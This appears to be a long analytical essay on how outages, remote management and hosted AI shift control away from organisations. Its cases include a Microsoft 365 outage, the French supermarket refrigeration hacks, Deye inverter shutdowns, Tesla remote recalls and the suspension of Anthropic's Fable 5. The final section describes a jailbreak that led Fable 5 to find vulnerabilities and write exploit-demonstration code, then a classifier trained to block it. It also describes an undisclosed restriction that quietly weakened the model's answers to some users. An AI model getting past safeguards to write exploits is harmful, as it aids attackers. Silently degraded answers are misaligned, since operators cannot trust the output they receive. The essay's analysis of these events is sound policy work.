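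According to an internal memo, Lamanna also said that the component had gone through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". The crews that La Porte and Consolini studied would have treated small failures as warnings, but a company that recovers from them every time can easily come to see them as proof that its safeguards work.

### Hospitals and courts

During the outage, staff at a hospital or a court could not restart the email servers themselves, because their organisations had given Microsoft control of the email system when they moved to the cloud. For much of 12 and 13 November, Microsoft could not use that control effectively either, and no one else gained it.

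In England, the National Health Service (NHS) used other computer systems and paper records to keep essential care going. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage affected hundreds of hospitals, family doctors' practices and community services, kept some operations from going ahead, and disrupted urgent referrals, including for cancer. According to Arab News' *England’s health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage*, a union leader said that emergency call handlers could not pass on patients' details in the usual way, which was creating a large backlog, but that life-threatening call-outs appeared to be unaffected.

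Unity Health Toronto, a Canadian hospital network, declared a "code grey", its signal for an infrastructure failure. But Enikos.gr's *Παγκόσμιο «μπλακάουτ» στη Microsoft* cites a report by the Canadian broadcaster CBC that patient care was not affected at a Toronto hospital network with email problems. Hospitals seem to have kept the most urgent care going, while the harm fell on people waiting for a referral, a prescription or an operation.

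In Manchester, a judge sent the jurors home because of the delays. Courts elsewhere received requests for more time, including one from lawyers at the US Department of Justice. A court can usually grant more time without much harm, but some matters cannot wait. Lotz (2026), in *How the Microsoft outage impacted courts and governments*, reports that Maine's courts warned they might not have received emailed requests for protection orders, which keep people safe from someone who threatens them.

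A person who sent such a request might not have known that the court had never seen it. If the courthouse had been closed, she would at least have known to go somewhere else. A consultant to American state courts told Lotz that courts typically have manual back-up plans, but these plans help only if the people who need the court hear about them in time.

The failure did not affect every organisation. Deutschlandfunk's *Microsoft-Panne* (2026) reported on 13 November that German federal agencies were working normally and that the national railway, Lufthansa and Frankfurt airport had at first reported no problems.

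### Who could repair other failures

WHDH's *Microsoft reports progress as it works to recover email and other services* reported that Tony Burke, an Australian minister, said Microsoft had likened the outage to the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024. In that failure, a flawed update to CrowdStrike's security software made Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, another case of a protective measure causing harm. The update disabled about 8.5 million devices, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Outage*, and hospitals in several countries postponed operations.

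The comparison is fair on scale, but in 2024 the operators had the broken machines in their own buildings. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but many computers crashed before they could receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them one by one. Operators still needed instructions from outside. A spokesperson for Epic, whose software holds many hospitals' patient records, said it was "largely waiting on updates from CrowdStrike", according to Bangkok Post's *Hospitals around the world hobbled by massive tech outage*.

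Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, had a serious failure in October 2025. Two automated processes that maintained internet addresses interfered with each other and deleted the address of a widely used database service in Virginia. Amazon's engineers had to restore the address by hand, and services that depended on the database took many more hours to recover.

Later that month, a faulty configuration change in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, disrupted Microsoft 365 for more than eight hours, according to Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025). In March 2026, drone strikes damaged buildings at AWS sites in the Gulf.

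| Event | Trigger | How it spread | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Flawed security update | The update went to many customers at once | Operators' technicians, with instructions from CrowdStrike |
| AWS, October 2025 | Clash between automated processes | Other services depended on one database | AWS |
| Azure, October 2025 | Faulty configuration change | Many services used the same infrastructure | Microsoft |
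| AWS in the Gulf, March 2026 | Drone strikes | Customers lost what ran at the damaged sites | AWS, once its staff could work there safely |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Hidden defect under unusual load | Redirected traffic overloaded more servers | Microsoft |

Only the drone strikes were deliberate. Customers of the Gulf sites could protect themselves by keeping a working copy in another region, but this would have helped Exchange Online customers little in November, because the overload spread between regions.

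Faults do not always spread through interconnected systems. In January 2026, a power interruption hit one of the separate zones in Azure's western United States region. The damage stayed largely within that zone, and Microsoft restored the main equipment in about two hours, according to CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage*. This gives some support to Leveson, since the designers had separated the zones to contain such faults.

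### Do large clouds fail less often?

Defenders of the cloud reply that people who remember its large failures forget the many small ones that happened when organizations ran their own servers. A big provider has engineers on duty day and night and spare machines in several buildings. A small hospital that ran its own email server might have had only one technician, and nobody to fix the server when that person was on holiday.

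The reply is plausible, but the figures are incomplete. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, found in its yearly surveys that the share of operators who had suffered an outage in the previous three years fell from 78 per cent in 2020 to 53 per cent in 2024. The surveys cover companies' own data centres as well as commercial ones, so they show that data centres have become more dependable, but not that the cloud is the reason.

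Microsoft 365 has had several long incidents in a short time. Besides the outage in November, Microsoft's *MO1221364* (2026) records one in January that lasted nearly ten hours. Suped's *microsoft 365 outage disrupts exchange online mail flow* (2026) describes another that lasted from 31 August to 3 September, although the main flow of email had recovered by 1 September.

The January and November outages together lasted 33 hours and 40 minutes. Even if every user had lost all service throughout, it would still have worked for 99.6 per cent of the year. Including the whole late-summer incident lowers this to about 98.8 per cent. Many small organisations would have struggled to do better, but nobody can check this because organisations such as clinics do not publish reports on their email server failures.

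The cost is also uncertain. The Anderson Economic Group, an American consultancy, estimated the losses from the November outage at about 7 billion dollars. Microsoft has more than 450 million paid commercial subscriptions, according to KSL's *Microsoft outage shows the risks of relying on a single technology provider*, so the average loss is about 15 dollars per subscription. Few customers would buy a second email system to avoid a loss of that size. But losses vary widely, and a patient whose cancer referral is delayed may lose far more than an office that sends its messages a day late.

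Even if the cloud fails less often, its failures affect all its customers at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run their own email server, and each server is down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. On average, 10 hospitals are without email at any moment, and there are almost never more than 30. Suppose they all then move to one provider that is down only 0.4 per cent of the time. The average falls to 4 and each hospital loses email less often, but for about 35 hours a year all 1,000 are without it at the same time.

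Ten hospitals hit by an outage can send patients to neighbouring hospitals or borrow their staff, but a thousand hit at the same time cannot, and they will all be phoning the same laboratories, pharmacies and ambulance services. A hospital that compares providers only by its own hours of downtime will choose the shared one, and may be right to. A health ministry that adds up the consequences across all hospitals could reasonably prefer several providers, or at least a separate way to send urgent messages.

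Many companies sell cloud services, but customers' alternatives are limited. Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took more than 60 per cent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. Buying from different companies does not guarantee independence, since one supplier may rely on another. During the November outage, the tools that connect OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI services to Microsoft 365 also malfunctioned, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026). A hospital that used either company's AI assistant to search its email would have lost the search tool along with the email.

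## Equipment that is managed from a distance

The third premise of the argument that control is weakening is that providers manage equipment remotely. In the Microsoft outage, hospitals lost a service that ran entirely in another company's buildings. A freezer, bus or tractor is on the operator's own premises, where staff can reach it and shut it off if necessary, but a company in another country may still be able to change how it works.

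### The path of a command

Suppose a technician at the provider wants to lower the temperature of the cold room from 2 degrees Celsius to 1. She logs in to the management server, selects the store and enters the new temperature. The server checks that her account is allowed to change the store's settings and queues the command for the cold room's controller. The store's router normally blocks connections opened from outside, so the controller opens a connection to the server and keeps it open. The server sends the command over this connection.

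The controller checks that the message comes from the right server and that the figure is within the permitted range, then stores it. From then on it runs the compressor until the sensor reads 1 degree instead of 2. It also sends the technician's screen a confirmation, but only that it stored the setting. If someone has left the door open, the room will stay warm, and she will find out only from later readings.

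The same connection can carry four different powers.

| Power | What its holder can do | Example in the cold room |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read sensors, alarms and records | Notice at 3 a.m. that the room is warming |
| Configure | Change settings within the limits of the software | Start a defrost |
| Update | Replace the software | Close a security hole, or remove the limits |
| Disable | Stop the equipment or prevent it from starting | Switch off the cooling |

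The power to update is the broadest, because new software can change what the other three powers allow. Manufacturers usually protect it with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that the controller checks before it installs anything. The signature proves where the software came from, but not that it is safe or that the store manager wants it. The provider may not need to send a command to disable equipment. If a machine has to renew its licence with a server every month, the provider can stop it by closing the account.

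An owner may hold all four powers, but often has only a login to observe the equipment and change a few settings, while the provider alone controls updates. The provider's government may be able to order the company to use its access, openly through sanctions or secretly through intelligence law. An intruder gets whatever powers the stolen password or software flaw provides.

### The night of 11 October 2026

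Charles Dezon, who manages a supermarket in Gradignan, near Bordeaux, thinks the attack on his shop began at about 11 p.m. Nobody noticed until 4 a.m., when a delivery driver found the stockroom flooded. The cold room had reached 50 degrees and set off the sprinklers, according to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*.

Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* reports that intruders reached refrigeration controllers across France and kept them defrosting for so long that the heaters warmed the food. At one supermarket near Bordeaux, the attackers changed a freezer's setting from −22 to 150 degrees. A technician there saw several settings change every second, which suggests that a program was making the changes. Amir Preminger of the security firm Claroty told the magazine that he did not think the attack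 was sophisticated, but he thought it was deliberate because mistyping a number would not start a defrost.

The French authorities later counted about 700 targeted sites and at least 15 fires. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* reports that most of the sites were supermarkets, but that the attackers also hit butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories. The lost food is estimated to be worth tens of millions of euros. At the same time, the attackers targeted several small hydroelectric plants, with effects that France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, called "moderate", according to Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026).

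### Old controllers on the open internet

Many of the controllers came from Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer. It said most were "legacy" models, which no longer received security updates. Others were newer models running outdated software. Global Security Mag's *Incident de sécurité ciblant les contrôleurs à distance des installations de réfrigération* (2026) carries an ANSSI notice that also names controllers sold under the Copeland and Dixell brands.

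*France's Supermarket Fridges Were Vulnerable Online for Months* (2026) gives the best picture of the situation before the attack. Its publisher, IPinfo, sells data about internet addresses and scans the internet every week. Five days before the attack, it found 1,331 Danfoss control pages in France that anyone could open by typing the address. Of these, 527 belonged to controllers that Danfoss no longer supported, and another 609 lacked fixes that Danfoss had published. Only 195 had every known fix. About three quarters of the pages had been online at the same address since at least the end of March.

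Opening a control page is not the same as breaking in through it, and IPinfo does not know which shops the attackers hit or how they got in. Help Net Security's *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (2026) reports that, after a second wave of attacks in November, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont said it had exploited the same flaw as the first and that many of the freezers were too old to have a patch. Missing updates therefore probably let the intruders in, though this has not been publicly proven.

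The attack was possible because the equipment could be reached over the internet and was missing updates. Without remote access, somebody would have had to enter 700 buildings in one night. But remote access would have got them only to a login page if there had been no flaw or weak password to exploit.

IPinfo concludes that stores mostly responded to the attack by disconnecting their controllers instead of updating them. Two days after the attack, only 316 of the 1,331 control pages were still online at the same address, and the number of fully updated controllers had fallen from 195 to 54. Updating would not have kept the controllers safe for long. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Action After Danfoss Reveals Critical Flaw* reports that on 20 November Danfoss confirmed a critical flaw in its current series that an attacker can exploit without logging in, and said that the fix would have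 to wait for a later version of the software. In the meantime, Danfoss advised customers to keep the controllers off the open internet.

Stores had put their refrigeration controls online for ordinary reasons. European food-safety rules require a timestamped record of temperatures and an alarm if they rise abnormally, and a connection also lets a technician diagnose a fault without driving to the shop. Contracts with vendors sometimes require remote access. ANSSI's emergency team told stores to check their insurance terms before cutting off data to their refrigeration contractors. But a store can keep a record, sound an alarm and give its contractor access through an encrypted private connection without making its control page public.

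It is harder to say who should have fixed the controllers. Dominique Schelcher, head of the retail group Coopérative U, said its stores got them from refrigeration contractors rather than buying them from Danfoss. Danfoss said it had long advised customers to install updates and replace old models. Both statements can be true. The manufacturer could write a fix without knowing which shop needed it, the contractor could install it but might not be paid to, and the shop whose food was at risk may never have seen the advice.

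A simple temperature limit might have prevented the fires even after the intruders got in. No freezer needs to reach 50 degrees, let alone 150. American agencies have since advised operators to set safe operating limits, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*. An intruder who controls the software may be able to remove a software limit, so a separate thermostat that cuts power to the heater would be safer. Stephan Moelans, who runs the Belgian refrigeration company Sabcobel, told the news agency Belga that a thorough repair requires both physical changes to the units and a software update.

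### The accusation against Iran

On 9 November, France accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards of the October attack. A joint report by French intelligence and cybersecurity agencies named the Shahid Kaveh unit and three alleged members, and the Paris prosecutor asked for international arrest warrants.

The evidence is circumstantial. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises* (2026) reports that the attackers' servers had also searched for industrial equipment of the make used in the hydroelectric plants, and that a propaganda channel began claiming the attack on 13 October. Investigators also found traces of Farsi and, according to the prosecutor, internet addresses that pointed to devices in Iran. A careful impostor could plant a few words of Farsi or route traffic through another country, but would find it harder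 to imitate a unit's servers and habits over several operations, which the French agencies also rely on as evidence. Reuters could not establish exactly how the agencies had reached their conclusion, but three people told it that Microsoft had privately blamed Iran at least two weeks earlier.

Iran's foreign ministry rejected the accusation the next day as "baseless and one-sided". It said a government that "cannot even manage the temperature of its own refrigerators" was trying to blame foreigners, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran rejects France's 'baseless, one-sided accusations' on fridge cyberattack* (2026). The Tribune's *Iran blames Israeli "disinformation machine" for French fridge-hack* reports that on 16 November a ministry spokesman said Israel was orchestrating such claims to win public support for a wider war.

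By then, intruders had also attacked refrigeration units in other European countries, putting them into defrost on the night of 1 November. Sabcobel's technicians worked until morning to disconnect the units. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (2026) lists nine affected countries, among them Belgium, Sweden, Ireland and Portugal, and AFP later counted at least 11 outside France. The second wave hit more than 100 establishments, far fewer than the first. Moelans said that most of his customers had moved to a secure connection after the French attack, which may partly explain the lower number.

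France's accusation concerned the October wave. CNN's Ronald and Bairin (2026) wrote in *France blames Iran for ‘unprecedented’ supermarket fridge cyberattack* that it was still unclear whether the two waves were connected. Freezers also failed at at least six American military shops in August. The Pentagon regards Iran as a suspect, according to a person familiar with the investigation, but has not publicly confirmed that there was an attack.

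An essay in Social Europe points out that naming the attacker does not explain why anyone could manipulate the refrigeration of 700 shops remotely. That question would remain even if Iran's denial were true, because anyone could access the control pages.

### Exposed controllers and provider clouds

Most of the French controllers seem to have been managed through a device in the shop, not through the cloud as in the cold-room example. IPinfo found 98 per cent of the Danfoss control pages on telecom companies' networks rather than in data centres, which suggests that the page usually ran on a device connected to the shop's own internet line.

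An exposed controller accepts connections from outside, so strangers can try to break into it, and its manufacturer may be unable to see or repair it. A cloud-managed controller connects only to the provider's server, so strangers have no control page to open at the shop. The provider can update every controller at once, but an intruder who takes over the server may also reach the controllers in every shop.

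Central management seems to have helped in Sweden, where the supermarket chain ICA said that the attack affected a small number of stores connected outside its central network. This is some evidence that one well-protected access point can be safer than a separate one in every shop, although it rests on the company's own account, and the network belonged to the retailer rather than to a refrigeration provider.

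In November, an attack on a supplier of refrigeration equipment affected three of the French blood service's sites. The attackers tried to change temperature and defrost settings, but alarms alerted the staff in time, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Could Remotely Shut Down Supermarket Freezers*. Employees moved some of the blood to other cold stores. Dezon's supermarket, by contrast, learned of its attack from a delivery driver. The blood service's staff could not stop the intrusion themselves, but they knew about it, had the authority to act and had somewhere else to put the blood.

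### When the provider uses its own power

A provider keeps its own access to equipment even when better security keeps intruders out. Solar inverters convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and the grid use. In November 2024, inverters in the United States and some other countries stopped working. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the shutdown had come from China and had led to a commercial dispute between Deye, a Chinese manufacturer, and Sol-Ark, an American company that sells inverters. Owners of Deye inverters saw a message saying that they were not allowed to use the devices in their country. Reuters could not determine how many inverters stopped or whether the grid suffered.

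The owners lost the use of equipment they had bought and installed on their own property. The purpose seems to have been to enforce sales territories, not to attack anyone's electricity supply. Security officials worry that a manufacturer or its government could switch off very many inverters at once and destabilise a grid. The 2024 incident makes this easier to imagine because it shows that remote shutdown works, but it is not evidence that anyone has planned a shutdown on that scale or that a grid would collapse.

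Ruter, the company responsible for public transport in and around Oslo, investigated whether manufacturers could control its buses remotely before any had done so. In 2025 it took two electric buses underground, away from outside signals, and examined how they communicated. One was made by the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and the other by the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter found that Yutong could access its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, and that this access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates in this way.

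Ruter found no way for someone in China to drive its buses remotely, despite what some headlines implied, and it reported no case in which Yutong had stopped a bus. The cameras were not connected to the internet. Yutong said that it obeyed local laws and used the data for maintenance and improvements. Ruter also found that it could take a bus offline fairly easily, because all the bus's communication passed through one point, but the bus would then lose remote updates as well. Ruter planned to inspect updates before they reached its buses and to set stricter security requirements for new buses, rather than give up remote access altogether.

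With farm machinery, the usual complaint is about repair. A farmer can fit a new part to a modern tractor and still be unable to use it until someone with the right software authorizes the part. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission and two states sued Deere, the maker of John Deere tractors, alleging that it supplied fully functional repair software only to its own dealers, so farmers had to wait for a dealer, sometimes during a harvest, and pay the dealer's prices. Deere denied breaking the law and has offered repair tools to farmers.

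This kind of lock needs no remote command, because Deere chose the restriction when it designed the tractor and the software enforces it even when the tractor is offline. The lock shifts some control over repairs from the farmer to Deere and its dealers.

Remote locks can also protect owners. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machines worth nearly 5 million dollars from a Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of the machines reached Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked them remotely. CNN's source was an unnamed local contact. If the account is right, the lock worked in the dealership's interest, but the case also shows that someone other than the driver can immobilise a harvester. It is not evidence that Deere has ever done this to a farmer who paid for one.

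### Goods tethered to their seller

*The Tethered Economy* (2019), by the legal scholars Chris Jay Hoofnagle, Aniket Kesari and Aaron Perzanowski, calls a product tethered if it stays connected to its seller, which often makes it depend on the seller to work normally. The buyer of an old-fashioned refrigerator needed the manufacturer only if it broke, but the buyer of a tethered one also has to consider how long the manufacturer will support it, what the manufacturer may change and whether it will work with other companies' products.

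Their main concern is how the connection changes contract enforcement. A seller who believed a customer had broken the terms used to have to decide whether a lawsuit was worth the trouble. If the seller sued, a judge could find that the term was unlawful or the customer had done nothing wrong. A seller with a remote link can enforce the term immediately and at almost no cost, and the customer has to go to court to get the product working again. The Deye owners were in this position. Some may have bought from dealers who had no right to sell to them, but their inverters stopped before anyone had heard their side.

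Hoofnagle and his co-authors also argue that tethers weaken competition, because a customer whose equipment, data and accessories all depend on one seller finds it expensive to leave. They accept that connected products have benefits, and their account is mainly about consumers. A railway or a hospital can negotiate terms that a household cannot. But Coopérative U is a large buyer, and its stores had no direct contract with the maker of their controllers.

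The shops in the French attack had a different problem, which was too little help from the manufacturer. Danfoss ended support for its older controllers in 2023, but they were still connected to the internet. A law or contract that protected the shops only from an overbearing seller would not have helped.

### Repair by remote update

The case for remote updates is strongest where leaving a machine unrepaired could kill someone. In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could stop a Jeep on a highway through its mobile connection. Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Like the old French controllers, they could be attacked remotely but not repaired remotely, so the company posted USB sticks to the owners, who had to install the update themselves or visit a dealer.

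A workshop recall depends on the owner opening a letter, making an appointment and giving up the car for a day. According to most official American estimates, only about two thirds to three quarters of recalled cars get repaired, with lower rates for older cars.

A remote recall by Tesla in 2021 reached almost every affected car. In October of that year, Tesla sent a faulty update to 11,704 cars whose drivers were testing new driving software. The update could cause false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla found the problem within hours and released a correction within about two days. By 29 October, all but 17 of the cars had the correction, a completion rate of more than 99.8 per cent. These drivers had volunteered to test software, so they were probably quicker than most to install it. Remote updating had also introduced the fault. But if a workshop recall of two million cars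 reached 70 per cent of them, 600,000 would stay unrepaired, compared with 4,000 at a completion rate of 99.8 per cent.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all the Teslas on American roads, over Autopilot, a feature that steers and keeps the car's speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, had spent more than two years investigating crashes and concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. It linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse by drivers. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to send an update with more prominent warnings and further checks on drivers' attention.

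In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked, because updated cars were still crashing and its preliminary tests of them had raised concerns. The agency later cited 20 crashes of updated cars. Opening an inquiry does not establish that the remedy failed, and the 20 crashes are hard to interpret without knowing how far the cars had driven and how many crashes the update prevented. But the inquiry does show a weakness in comparing completion rates, which measure how many vehicles received a repair rather than how many became safe. That difference matters more for a new warning, which helps only if the driver responds to it, than for a defective airbag that a mechanic has replaced.

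NHTSA also objected that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. Defenders of ownership would normally welcome both features, since they left the decision to the car's owner. NHTSA saw them as gaps in the remedy, because other people on the road had no say in whether the driver switched the safeguard off.

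## AI systems that run on the provider's servers

An organisation that uses an AI model over the internet usually has no part of the model on its premises, so if the provider withdraws the model, the organisation has nothing left of it. In contrast, a car owner who no longer trusts her car's software can park the car and still have it.

### What happens to a query

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to turn doctors' notes into letters for patients. The hospital's software sends the notes and instructions for the letter to the provider's servers. These servers store the model's weights (the numbers set during training), which the hospital never receives. Before the text reaches the model, a classifier (a smaller AI system that looks for dangerous requests) may block it or send it to a weaker model. Otherwise, the model writes the letter, a second filter may check it, and the server sends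 it to the hospital.

The provider can therefore read what the hospital sends, although the contract may limit how long the provider keeps the text and how it uses it. The provider can also change these limits. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around its safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The provider also sets the filters, chooses which version of the model answers, and decides when to retire it. Many customers buy access through a cloud company such as AWS, which can close their accounts too.

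The alternative is a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory, so the hospital would need several expensive processors working together and staff who can run them. If it rented the machines from a cloud company, that company could end its access, but the hospital could take its copy of the weights elsewhere.

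The table assumes that the operator runs the open model on its own machines.

| Power | Model | Provider | Operator | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Hosted | Weights and stored queries | Answers only | Through the provider |
| | Open weights | Weights, but not how others use them | Weights and its own records | Weights, like anyone else |
| Change | Hosted | Yes | Only its instructions and the settings on offer | By ordering the provider |
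| | Open weights | Only in later releases | Yes, with enough skill | By ordering each operator it can find |
| Refuse a change | Hosted | Yes, unless the law requires it | Only while the old version is on offer | By ordering the provider |
| | Open weights | Only through the licence | Yes | By ordering each operator it can find |
| Stop | Hosted | For every customer at once | Its own use | For every customer, through the provider |
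| | Open weights | No | Its own use | One operator at a time |
| Continue if the provider withdraws | Hosted | Yes, for its own use | Only with another model | Only with another model |
| | Open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A neural network is opaque even to its makers, so having the weights does not let the hospital understand the model. But the hospital can test an open model for as long as it likes without anyone suddenly replacing it. Without the provider's help, it also has to watch for misuse and repair flaws itself, and if it runs the same model for years, it may end up like the French shops with unsupported refrigeration controllers.

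### When the answers change

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June, and many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics.

But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got full marks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor repeated the test with numbers that were not prime. The March version called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost none of them prime. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that it had not lost an ability, because neither version could do the task. Chen's group later added 500 non-prime numbers to its own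 test, and the score still fell from 84 per cent in March to 51 per cent in June, which is about what a model would get by answering "no" every time. This suggests that the March version had some skill after all.

The group also found that far fewer of GPT-4's programming answers ran directly in June. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the June version put formatting marks around its code, and that the test counted this as a failure without checking the code itself.

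This criticism matters less to an operator than to someone who wants to know whether AI is getting worse. If the hospital's software is built for plain text and a new version of the model adds formatting marks, the letters may not go out, even if the model writes better than before. OpenAI gave the two versions dated names and let developers keep using the older one. A careful operator can therefore put off a change, but only until the provider retires the old version.

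Users of the ChatGPT website have less say than developers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. So many people complained that it restored the model for paying users within days. It removed GPT-4o again in February 2026 and has since retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT. Retiring a model shifts control from users to the provider, which can keep the weights and could bring the model back.

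Operators may not know that they are getting weaker answers. According to AI Central's *Grounded*, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a restriction that deliberately weakened its answers to requests classified as work on developing advanced language models. Anthropic had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document but did not notify the users affected. Developers noticed within hours. Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to tell users whenever a different model handled their request, but it kept the restriction. The quick discovery is encouraging, but these developers were expert programmers looking for the new model's limits, and a hospital clerk who got a weaker answer would probably have blamed her own instructions.

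### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence work.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to end access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time.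 By 9:59 p.m., according to AI Central, programs that called either model got an error message.

Anthropic's other models kept working. Arvutimaailm's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that new sessions in Anthropic's own products moved to another model, while sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error. Organisations that had built Fable 5 into their own software had to switch models themselves.

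The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the suspension kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models it had tested, whereas the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

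On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return for what Anthropic called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later, and customers regained access on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the product was somewhat different from the one customers had used before.

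The suspension shows that a government can stop a hosted model around the world within hours by writing to one company. This power can be crude. The order was about foreign nationals, and nobody in government had publicly decided that American customers should lose the model too, but they did because the provider could not separate the two groups. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. Such checks would let providers apply a future order more precisely, but would also give them more information about all their users.

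Customers abroad had no say in a decision that the US government made for its own security. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said that the suspension had affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty.

### Notice periods and terms of use

A provider can also end access for its own reasons. In August 2026 SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs, completed its purchase of Cursor, a popular programming tool that offers models from several companies. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because other Musk companies had broken them. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, giving the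 longest notice the contract provided, and said Cursor would get none of its future models.

Cursor's users therefore had 76 days to prepare, compared with less than five hours for Fable 5's users. They could also keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor by buying access directly from OpenAI, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026).

The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new cut-off date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that gives Cursor, now called Grok Build, access to all GPT-6 models. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the agreement includes stronger protections on how customers may use the models. Neither company has published these protections in detail, and OpenAI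 has not explained why it changed its mind. Developers who spent the autumn moving to another model turned out not to have needed to.

OpenAI ended the contract on the grounds that a provider has to know how customers use its models. The US Department of Defense rejected a similar argument from Anthropic in February 2026. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened the company's business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

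The department argued that the law and elected officials should determine how the armed forces use a tool, and that no supplier should have a veto. This is a serious argument because voters cannot remove the head of a company. Anthropic answered that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that act without a human, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. A supplier may also know more than the buyer about its model's weaknesses. Knowing that a model is unreliable gives a company good reason to warn the buyer or refuse the sale, but does not obviously give it the right to decide what the military may do.

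The two sides also disagreed about who could change the model. Government lawyers warned that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it could not do so once the model was running on the government's own systems. If this is right, the armed forces were more like an operator running a model with open weights, and Anthropic's restrictions depended on the contract and on how it had trained the model.

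### What providers and regulators gain

The powers that operators lose help providers prevent misuse. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposes that developers let people use a powerful model through a controlled channel without giving them the model itself. Users can then benefit from its safe abilities, while the developer blocks the dangerous ones and prevents users from copying or modifying the model. The developer can also give different people different access and change the rules when it learns of a new danger.

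With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, most customers got the model with strong filters, while a few organisations that protect important systems got it with fewer restrictions. If the weights had been open, attackers and defenders would have had the same access from the first day. When Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak, Anthropic could change the filter for all its customers at once.

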